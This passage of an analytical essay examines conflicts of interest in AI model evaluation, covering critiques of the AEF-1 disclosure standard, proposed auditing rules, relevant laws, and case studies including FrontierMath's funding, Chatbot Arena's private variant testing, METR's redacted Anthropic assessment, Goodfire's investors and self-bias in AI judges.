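Bak-Coleman's first objection is that the employment question covers only simultaneous work, so it misses an assessor who left the developer last month, just finished a consulting contract, or is considering a job offer. He writes that every conflict of interest policy he has read takes recency into account in some way. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many medical journals use, looks back 36 months for most kinds of tie.

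Either window would change the result for the invented team. If the assessors had submitted their report to *PNAS* on November 4, 2026, they would have had to consider ties since November 2022. P-12's contract and P-07's job offer both fall well inside that period, though the offer would count only if the journal treats an offer as an interest. Neither tie would automatically disqualify anyone, because this kind of look-back rule decides what authors disclose. That makes a long window easier to defend in a small field, where a ban of the same length might leave few qualified people.

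The next gap is that the ban on control in §2.2 applies only to the developer whose system is under evaluation. The clause therefore allows a developer to control an evaluator that assesses its competitors, though the evaluator would still have to disclose that developer's shares under §2.4(3). Bak-Coleman gives Goodfire as a possible case, since Anthropic invested in it in 2025 and it now assesses OpenAI, but he adds that the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control.

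For comparison, he cites the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology for people who write treatment guidelines. These rules treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. This falls between disclosure and exclusion, and an evaluation team could easily copy it. A person with a tie to a competitor could help build the test but have no say over the scoring rules or the pass mark. The log would then show whether the team had kept to the arrangement.

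Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about assessors' ties to family, friends and colleagues. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal Andy's sister or father. An assessor can transfer a financial stake to a relative in an afternoon and then truthfully answer "No" to a question about their own holdings, even if they expect to benefit from the stake later.

His remaining objections are that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access to a developer's models, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Nearly every outside assessor hopes for future access, so a checklist question about it would get the same answer almost every time. It would be more useful to change the contract so that the developer cannot easily punish a bad report. Donors' holdings differ between evaluators, so a reader could learn something from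 their disclosure. But an evaluator may not know what its donors own, so the standard would have to require it to ask.

Bak-Coleman's claim about gaps concerns the checklist's specific questions. The general rule in §2.4 already covers potential conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator could use it to disclose a job offer, a former employer or a sister's shares. In Bak-Coleman's example, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", but METR reported the job talks in its own disclosure section, which he links to as evidence. The general rule can therefore work when an evaluator takes it seriously. It works less well when an evaluator answers only the listed questions, or when a reader compares checklists without opening the notes.

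Bak-Coleman's complaint about length is less convincing. He contrasts AEF-1's 19 or so pages with the medical editors' policy of roughly one page, but AEF-1 also covers access to models and transparency about methods. His complaint about its sources is stronger. Nearly all of its 39 references are specific to AI, about a third are to the authors' own work, and he found no engagement with the large existing literature on conflicts of interest. AEF-1 could easily have taken a look-back period from that literature.

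The only response Bak-Coleman reports came before this criticism, when people involved in the project contacted him after his first post, in November, and pointed him to AEF-1. His examples in that post of staff moving around the field included Page Hedley, who runs the standards organisation Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Guidelight publishes all this on its website, but anyone assessing an evaluation has to look for it, because it is attached to a biography rather than to a decision.

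### Proposals for stricter rules

In its letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum gave AEF-1 as one example of how to standardise conditions for evaluators and wrote that "far more work will be necessary". The letter sets out its own five conditions. Besides the bans on ownership and contingent payment, evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies, and should "disclose and mitigate" potential conflicts. Mitigation goes beyond AEF-1's general rule on conflicts, since an evaluator might have to move P-07 to other work as well as report the job offer.

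The other conditions deal with the developer's power over the evaluator. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to publish the terms of their access and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact text only temporarily and only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators should get the same access as highly privileged employees and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues if they publish something unflattering. This protection addresses Andy's fear of losing future invitations, although the letter doesn't specify who would provide the funding.

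None of the five conditions mentions past jobs, job offers or relatives. The signatories signed in a personal capacity, but several lead organisations that would get more work and better access if companies followed their advice. Transluce's chief executive signed, and OpenAI named Transluce as an embedded evaluator two months later. A declaration of interests would disclose such facts next to the signatures. These interests are no reason to reject the conditions, most of which would make work harder for evaluators as well as companies.

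Brundage and colleagues had gone further on personal stakes eight months before the letter. Their proposal has nearly fifty authors, some of them from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, though not every author endorses every claim. It borrows several rules from financial auditing. Auditors would list their affiliations and financial stakes in public registers. People moving in either direction between an auditor and a company it audits would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Audit firms would keep audits strictly separate from other paid work, such as consulting.

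A public register would supply the second table in the stake query. If each entry had a start date and an end date, an outsider could check whether a named assessor had a listed stake on the day of a decision without asking the evaluator. A cooling-off period would work earlier, by keeping P-12 off the team until enough time had passed since the consulting contract. The length of that period matters, but the proposal does not set it. A three-month rule would have let P-12 choose the networks in November, but a six-month rule would not have.

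Brundage and colleagues expect the small supply of experts to cause problems, because many people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them. Their proposal therefore bars lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, but lets other team members hold it if they disclose it. Someone who has recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question when a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people. They recognize that a lead auditor without conflicts might then act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, so they suggest requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings. The signature makes the lead auditor answerable for the result, but a reviewer would also need a log of who made each choice to expose a front.

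An assessor may own part of an AI company indirectly, through an index fund or through shares in another company that has invested in it. A former employee of a private company may want to sell their shares but be unable to. Brundage and colleagues leave the exact rules for such cases to later work. A register can still record the type of holding and whether the owner is free to sell, so that readers can judge how much the holding matters.

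The proposal also covers the evaluator's income. In other industries, a common warning level is when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator with equal income from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There are few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues think AI evaluation may need a higher limit, or evaluators that also work for other kinds of company. They think a ban on payment by result is necessary but not enough, and they want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company being audited. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed one possible way, a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

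### What published evaluations disclosed

Before AEF-1, evaluators told readers very little about themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published by developers or outside assessors between October 2023 and February 2025. It scored each report on nine aspects of reporting, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The scores measured only disclosure, so a badly run evaluation could score well if its report described it fully.

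Twelve of the 20 reports gave some information about the assessors' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record and perspective. Three detailed how the organisation chose the assessors, their conflicts of interest or the contracts behind the work. Even these three tended to describe the contracts of people hired to do the tasks for comparison with the model, not those of the core assessment team. Seven specified the assessors' resources, such as their level of access, computing power and time.

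The category that Staufer and colleagues call "integrity", which covers selection and pay, averaged 0.15 out of 2, the lowest of the nine. No report scored more than 1. The only reports to score above zero were Cohere's paper on its Aya model and two of Google's papers on Gemini, all from developers. Every report by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero. Independence is the selling point of these organisations, but at that time they documented it no better than the developers did.

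These figures are a baseline, not a description of evaluators today. The newest report in the sample is from February 2025, ten months before AEF-1, and METR's recent notes on payment, editing and redaction would surely score above zero. The sample is also small, and the researchers chose it for its focus on frontier systems, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Staufer and colleagues propose a standard "audit card" for each evaluation, with a checklist that covers who the assessors are, how they were selected and who pays them. To protect privacy, they would let assessors combine and anonymise information about their backgrounds. Readers would then be unable to link an assessor's stake to particular decisions. They might learn from a card that two of eight assessors had recently worked for the developer, but not whether those two had chosen the scoring rules or proofread the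 report. Staff codes are a better compromise, since the public can link P-07's stake to P-07's decisions without learning P-07's name. However, the field is so small that colleagues may be able to guess the name from a job title and a date.

The researchers also interviewed ten experts, some of whom said that people judge evaluators mostly informally, by reputation and impressions of their earlier work. An established organisation may do well under that system whether or not it discloses its ties, while a newcomer with no ties has no easy way to prove it.

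### What the law requires

No law described here requires an assessor to record a decision, its date and the assessor's stake together. Several require one or two of the three, usually for another purpose.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, titled "Record-keeping", requires high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, to log events automatically while they operate. The logs help companies and regulators trace faults after a system goes on sale, but they do not cover the people who tested it beforehand. Article 12 comes closest to naming an assessor in its rules for remote biometric identification, the technology that picks out a face in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended and who verified the match.

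Annex IV, a less well-known part of the Act, is more useful. It lists the technical documents that the provider of a high-risk system must prepare, including test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". This records who signed and when, but a signature at the end of a report does not show who settled the scoring rules halfway through the testing. Annex IV also does not require signatories to disclose their stakes. Providers give these documents to regulators on request, not to the public.

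Elsewhere in the Act, Article 68 creates a panel of scientific experts to advise the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models. Each expert must make a public declaration of interests. The European Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a citizen could then look up their declared interests, although the article does not connect the declarations to a log of the experts' decisions. The Act also requires the private bodies that certify certain high-risk systems to be independent of the provider and its competitors, so for them EU law already closes the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's clause on control.

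Frontier developers deal more often with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter generally agrees to involve independent external evaluators unless, for example, it searched early and found nobody qualified. It sends any available reports from those evaluators to the AI Office and explains why it chose them. These documents usually reveal which organisation did the work, but they are not a dated record of individual choices, and the explanation covers the evaluators' qualifications more than any stake they have in the outcome. The meaning of independence is still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop on the subject.

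American states have concentrated on what developers publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could meet the requirement on evaluators by stating that two outside organisations had tested the model, without naming individual assessors or disclosing their ties. The law requires dates for serious safety incidents, but not for the decisions that led to a release.

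New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and largely follows the Californian approach, but sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The independence requirement limits who may do the audit, but outsiders will still need a written record of an auditor's ties to check that the auditor meets it. More such laws may follow. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

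| Rule | Identity of the assessor | Date | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 (operating logs) | Only people who verify biometric matches | Times of use, for biometric systems | No |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV (test reports on high-risk systems) | Yes, by signature | Yes, for the report | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 68 (scientific panel) | Yes | No | Yes, in a public declaration |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually the organisation | Not for each decision | Independence, but no declaration |
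| California SB 53 | Only the extent of third parties' involvement | Not for evaluation decisions | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Not for evaluation decisions | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, from 2028 | Yearly audit | Independence |

If the developer in the invented evaluation released its model in California, it would have to publish a summary of the test and mention that an outside assessor took part. It could lawfully leave out P-07's name, the three hours between the first totals and the scoring rules, and the job offer.

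## Which real conflicts would a record have exposed?

The real cases below are messier than the invented evaluation. In each, someone involved knew about the stake, the access or the missing results from the start, but outsiders found out weeks or months later or had to piece the facts together from separate web pages.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and the best models at the time scored below 2%. Epoch AI kept most of the problems private to prevent them from leaking into training data. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2%.

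On the same day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper, with a new line thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI. Few people noticed until mid-January 2025, when a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong pointed out the change. The post also said that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

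Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. The contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the funding or the access until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI called its lack of openness a mistake and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had supported the idea of a held-out set.

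Two dated entries in a provenance record would have covered most of this. One would name OpenAI as the funder, and the other would show when Epoch AI first sent OpenAI problems and solutions. The access matters more than the money because many benchmarks have commercial sponsors, but a company that holds the answers could train on them, or just use them to choose between versions of its own model.

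In November 2024, however, only Epoch AI and OpenAI could have read those entries, because the contract that kept Epoch AI from disclosing its funder would have kept the record private too. A fixed form might still have helped, because readers can see when a field is left blank. If every benchmark paper had to include a line for its funder, Epoch AI could have written "withheld under contract", and readers would have known to be careful six weeks before the o3 result. The contributors could have asked about it before they agreed to write problems.

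No record could settle whether OpenAI used the problems improperly. An access log could show that OpenAI had the opportunity, but a verbal promise leaves no document to check. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, which some people took as a sign that the first score was inflated. Epoch AI said the difference might instead have come from OpenAI using a stronger harness or more computing power, or from the different problem sets, which had 180 problems in one test and 290 in the other. OpenAI staff added that the released model was not the one tested in December and that the company had tuned it for speed and everyday use. A run log that recorded the model version, problem set and computing budget would have let readers narrow down these explanations without relying on either organisation.

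Readers could date the disclosure precisely only because the website that hosted the paper keeps every version with its date. Although the site wasn't designed to expose conflicts of interest, its version history served as a small audit trail that Epoch AI could not rewrite.

### Chatbot Arena and the variants nobody saw

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings on a scale like chess's Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times for every loss. Small leads have commercial value. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point to public discussion of leads as small as 5 to 20 points.

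In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised second place on the LMArena leaderboard. That ranking belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. It changed the policy and published more than 2,000 of the votes. Meta said it experimented with all kinds of custom variants.

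Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million votes on 243 models. They reported that LMArena let some developers test many variants in private and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested the most, with 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4.

#### What 27 attempts are worth

Suppose that users like all 27 variants exactly equally. Each variant's measured score is then the same true value plus a random error, and the developer keeps the highest. For *n* variants, the expected error of the highest, in standard errors, is

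E[max] = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the density of the normal (bell) curve and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. A good approximation is the value of z for which Φ(z) = (n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25). For 27 variants, that fraction is 26.625/27.25, or 0.977, and 97.7% of a normal curve lies below two standard errors. The winner therefore scores about two standard errors too high by luck alone.

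If a variant has faced evenly matched opponents in 3,000 votes, the standard error of its win rate is 0.5/√3,000, or 0.9 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Elo points, so the standard error of the variant's score is about 6.3 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
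| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

A bonus of 13 points is large enough to publicize, and it would mislead a reader who knows some statistics. A single model has only a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high, so the reader would reasonably dismiss luck. But with 27 variants, the chance that at least one scores that high is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%.

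Singh and colleagues tested how much luck affects a model's score by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model on the leaderboard under different names. The copies finished 17 points apart. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models are on the leaderboard.

The winning variant's own record would not reveal that it was one of 27. The votes are genuine, the score follows from them, and a hash chain over them would pass every check. Only a log of every variant from the moment it enters the Arena would show the other 26. LMArena would not have to publish their scores, which developers may have good reasons to keep private. A label such as "one of 27 variants tested by this company" would let readers correct for the selection.

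LMArena had that log, since its software ran the votes, and Meta knew how many variants it had sent. Singh and colleagues had to reconstruct the count from outside, partly by asking the unnamed models in the Arena who had made them, which is not a reliable way to count. Bansal and Maini had described the same technique as a way for a dishonest voter to favour a particular model. A published log would have prevented a dispute over Google's count. A Google DeepMind researcher objected that the study had the wrong number, because Google had sent only one version of its Gemma 3 model for private testing, and the study's lead researchers promised a correction.

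#### LMArena's reply

LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness. It had announced its policy on private testing in March 2024, and any developer could submit variants, so it didn't think developers that submitted few had been treated badly. It saw no point in listing scores for models the public couldn't use. It compared the complaint to calling it unfair that the basketball player Stephen Curry shoots better than the league average. Building several versions and releasing the best is ordinary product development.

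The analogy is partly right. If the variants differ in quality, the winner is probably better than the rest, and users benefit when the developer releases it. But Curry's average comes from thousands of shots over many seasons. The Arena's problem is more like giving 27 equally good players a short trial and advertising the top score as that player's true level.

LMArena's better argument is that votes keep arriving after release. If the winner in the example collects another 27,000 votes and LMArena pools them with the first 3,000, the 13-point bonus from luck shrinks to a little over one point. If LMArena discards the early votes, the bonus disappears. Luck therefore distorts a ranking far more in its first days than later, but the first days are when developers announce their scores and journalists report them.

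Singh and colleagues also described an advantage that more votes would not remove. Developers whose models appear more often in the Arena collect more of its prompts and votes, and can train on them. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored this test, and that the study had undercounted open models by leaving out families such as Llama and Gemma. The first objection weakens the estimate of the benefit, but LMArena has the counts needed to resolve the dispute over access.

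Since then, LMArena has gained a larger financial stake in its relations with developers. It began as a university research project and became a company in 2025, raising $100 million that May. In September 2025 it started selling evaluations to businesses, including the developers it ranks, and by January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. A record built now would need a field for how much each ranked company pays LMArena, in addition to the field for the number of variants that it would already have needed in early 2025.

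### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of November 5, 2026 on Anthropic is a harder test, because METR disclosed far more than Epoch AI or LMArena had. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work began on August 12, lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The assessors conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

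The main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The assessors therefore had a lot of room for judgement, as P-07 did with the scoring rules.

#### The job talks

METR disclosed that it took no payment for the assessment and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. It truthfully answered "No" on simultaneous employment, and also disclosed the job talks, mentioned earlier, between one of its evaluators and Anthropic.

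This disclosure came earlier than FrontierMath's, since readers could learn of the job talks on the same day as the result. But the note said only that one evaluator was in talks, so readers could not judge how much that mattered. The talks could have started in August or in the last week of October, and the evaluator could have led the main estimate or only proofread the report. A register with the date of the first conversation, joined to a log of who did which analysis, would show when the talks began and what the evaluator worked on. METR could have read such a register during the work and moved the evaluator to other tasks. Anthropic, the company under assessment, knew about the talks before the public did because it was the other party to them.

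A log of who agreed with the conclusion would also help. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous. If METR recorded each assessor's own estimate before the team discussed it, a reader could remove the conflicted evaluator's estimate and see whether the result changed.

It isn't obvious which way the job talks would have pushed METR's assessment. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. News that the company was improving its models twice as fast might worry a regulator but please an investor. METR also criticised Anthropic where flattery would have been easy, finding that its public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is some evidence that the job talks did not soften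 the assessment.

Bak-Coleman gives two further examples of ties that AEF-1's employment question does not catch. One researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, was credited as a contributor to its GPT-4o safety report, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and was credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the AEF-1 checklist for that report does not mention the earlier job. Neither person hid the tie, and Bak-Coleman links to their personal websites for both. But readers usually won't search for each contributor by name, and the start and end dates of past jobs are among the easiest facts to put in a register.

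#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might speed up rival developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

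METR's table is close to a provenance record for redactions, because readers can use it to see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. A fuller record would add who at Anthropic approved each redaction, when, and why. The date would matter if, for example, Anthropic had asked for a redaction only after seeing the conclusion that the evidence supported. Anthropic's staff have a stake in a report about their employer shortly before a share sale, but they may also be the only people who can judge which details would help a rival.

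Two earlier reviews suggest that a contract's terms do not reliably predict what the public will see. In May, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and explained the differences. It recommended that readers use the original, which found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. Because METR kept both versions, readers could see what it thought before any changes.

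In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under harsher terms than the November assessment. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It made no redactions, and the review changed only in minor wording, clarifications and improvements to method. The November assessment had far more material removed despite its better formal terms, but it also drew on much more confidential data, whereas the October review used only Anthropic's internal risk report. Readers therefore need to know both what rights the developer had and how it used them.

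Another decision was how to describe AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research. The company's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

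"Not yet a factor of 2" and "roughly 2" are both fair descriptions of 1.97, just as 18% and 27.5% were both defensible results in the invented evaluation. A log of drafts would show who chose the wording and whether they had the private estimate when they chose it. METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic gave it both, but the public could not have done so in August.

#### Who may check METR's work?

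Anthropic did not immediately comment on the report when the Associated Press asked. One of its co-founders later wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By Brinsa's account, he also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets. Three weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it lets evaluators see the evidence and report on it because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. METR, however, wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

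A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on December 4. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential.

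An external anchor would be useful here. METR could have given an outside body a fingerprint of the unredacted report on November 5 without revealing its contents. If the committee ever received a copy, it could check its fingerprint against the original and confirm that nothing had been removed or reworded since METR finished the report. Anthropic could agree to this at almost no commercial cost. The committee would still have to judge the report's evidence.

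### Goodfire, an assessor with a rival's money

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators. The companies announced both facts publicly. Bak-Coleman put them side by side, but he does not establish whether Anthropic still holds its shares.

A shareholder in Anthropic might gain from bad news about OpenAI, so the obvious worry is that Goodfire would be too harsh. But OpenAI reportedly approached Goodfire about a takeover, and if Goodfire's owners hope for another offer, they have a reason to be gentle. These opposing interests may not cancel out. The investor's stake might affect which problems Goodfire looks for, while the hope of a sale might affect how it words what it finds.

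The stake query from the worked log would have missed both. It searches for assessors who hold a stake in the developer under evaluation. Here, a *rival* of the developer holds a stake in the assessor, and the developer itself has tried to acquire one. The register would need rows that run in the other direction:

| Holder | Interest in Goodfire | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shares | April 2025 | Not public |
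| OpenAI | Reported takeover approach | Not public | Declined, date not public |

The query would also need a list of each developer's competitors, so that a search for conflicts in an evaluation of OpenAI also finds shareholdings in Anthropic. For frontier models, that list would take a few minutes to write.

Almost anyone could have filled in the first row in time, including OpenAI, which had good reason to check who owned part of a company it was about to let into its offices. OpenAI may well have known about the investment and decided it was too small to matter. If so, it could have told readers in a sentence of the November announcement. Only senior staff at the two companies could have filled in the second row promptly, because companies usually keep takeover talks confidential.

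Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators would not have covered the investment either. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but here the company being evaluated invested in the evaluator. Bak-Coleman reports no reply from Goodfire, Anthropic or OpenAI, and nothing he found suggests that the investment has affected Goodfire's work.

### Companies that sell both training data and rankings

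Some companies sell training data to model developers and also publish rankings of those developers' models. Bansal and Maini use Scale AI as their main example. In 2024, Scale AI's website listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers, and its SEAL leaderboard ranked both companies' models. The test questions are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions resemble the data Scale AI sold.

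The most direct worry is that such a company will write a test that favors its customers. Bansal and Maini focus more on what could go wrong even if everyone is honest. A company may use the same experts to write training examples and to judge the results. If those experts like short answers with numbered steps, customers' models will learn to write that way, and the experts will then prefer those models' answers.

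To estimate the size of this effect, Bansal and Maini simulated two such companies, Alpha and Beta. OpenAI's GPT-4o played Alpha's experts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Beta's. The two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, so neither company had clearly better experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on Alpha's answers (model A) and another on Beta's (model B). Models A and B both answered 805 new questions, and both sets of experts judged the answers.

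| Judge | Preferred model A | Preferred model B | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 | 1040 |

Model A leads by 7 points when Alpha is the judge and trails by 81 when Beta is. This 88-point swing is several times what the best of 27 variants gained by chance.

Bansal and Maini also calculate a "self-bias" for each judge. For Alpha, they take the number of times Alpha preferred model A, subtract the number of times Beta did, and divide by the sum of the two. This gives 93/721, or 12.9%. The same calculation for Beta and model B gives 93/885, or 10.5%. They conclude that both judges favour their own model, but the numbers do not fully support this. Each judge made 803 choices between the same two models, so the difference must be 93 in both calculations, and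 the two percentages describe a single disagreement. That disagreement is much too large to be chance, but it could arise because Alpha favours A, Beta favours B, or both. Model B may also be better. Separating these explanations would require a judge with no connection to either model.

The judges were also AI models standing in for people, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about human experts. Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in the actual SEAL rankings. The paper's first page lists a second affiliation for one of them, DatologyAI, a company that sells help with selecting training data, so readers can take that into account.

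They propose a "Financial Incentive Statement", in which an evaluator would declare its business with the companies it ranks. They also mention the barriers that banks use to stop information passing between departments. The statement would work well for disclosing customers, whom Scale AI already named on its website, though not beside the rankings. It would need dates, because business relationships change. In June 2025, for example, Meta, one of the companies Scale AI ranked, bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and became its largest outside owner.

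For the shared experts, the evaluator would have to log which expert wrote which training data and which judged which answers, as well as listing its customers. Both logs would need to use the same staff codes. The evaluator could then recompute the ranking without any judgement of a customer's model by someone who had worked on that customer's data. Only the evaluator has both sets of files, so an outside auditor would need access to them to confirm the result.

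### The cases side by side

| Case | What outsiders could not easily see | When it came out | Field that would have shown it | Who could have read it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | OpenAI paid for the problems and held most of the solutions | December 20, 2024; widely noticed in January 2025 | Funder; date of access to the problems | Epoch AI and OpenAI |
| Chatbot Arena | Meta had tested 27 private variants | April 2025, by outside reconstruction | A log of every variant entered | LMArena; Meta for its own variants |
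| METR and Anthropic: job talks | When they began, and what the evaluator worked on | METR disclosed the talks with the report, in November 2026 | Dated register, joined to a log of tasks | METR, if told; Anthropic knew of the talks |
| METR and Anthropic: redactions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR disclosed the redactions with the report; the evidence is still secret | Log of redactions, with a fingerprint of the full text | METR and Anthropic |
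| Goodfire | A rival of OpenAI had invested in OpenAI's assessor | Public since April 2025; connected by Bak-Coleman in December 2026 | Owners of the assessor, with dates | Anyone who looked |
| Scale AI | Whether the same experts wrote training data and judged models | Customers were public; the overlap is unknown | Customers; staff codes on both kinds of work | Anyone for customers; Scale AI for experts |

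Records are best at exposing conflicts involving funding, access, timing and unreported runs. Each of these leaves a contract, a file transfer, a date or a database entry, which somebody can copy into a record without judging anyone's motives. However, the sample favours such conflicts, because these cases became known when somebody found a document or made a disclosure. A conflict that left no trace would not be in the table.

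In the FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena cases, the only people who could have read the decisive field in time already knew what it contained. Even a perfect log would not have informed the public if it stayed on Epoch AI's or LMArena's own servers. Epoch AI would have had to publish one line about its funder, and LMArena would have had to publish one number.

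## What if the assessor is itself an AI system?

Language models now do much of the work that people did in these cases. They score answers, write test questions and read transcripts that staff have no time to read. Researchers call a model that scores other models' output a *judge*. In the invented evaluation, a judge might read all hundred transcripts and count the break-ins. If it missed three of the 22, the result would fall from 22% to 19%, and the tested model would pass.

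An AI judge can have a conflict of interest even though it has no salary, shares or job offers, because it can be related to the model it assesses. It may be the same model, an earlier version, another product of the same developer, or the source of the assessed model's training data. The relation is worth recording, just as a shareholding is, because the conflict exists whether or not it affects the scores. A judge has a *tilt* if it scores related models' answers higher than equally good answers from unrelated models. Researchers can test for a tilt without claiming to know what the judge wants, or whether it wants anything.

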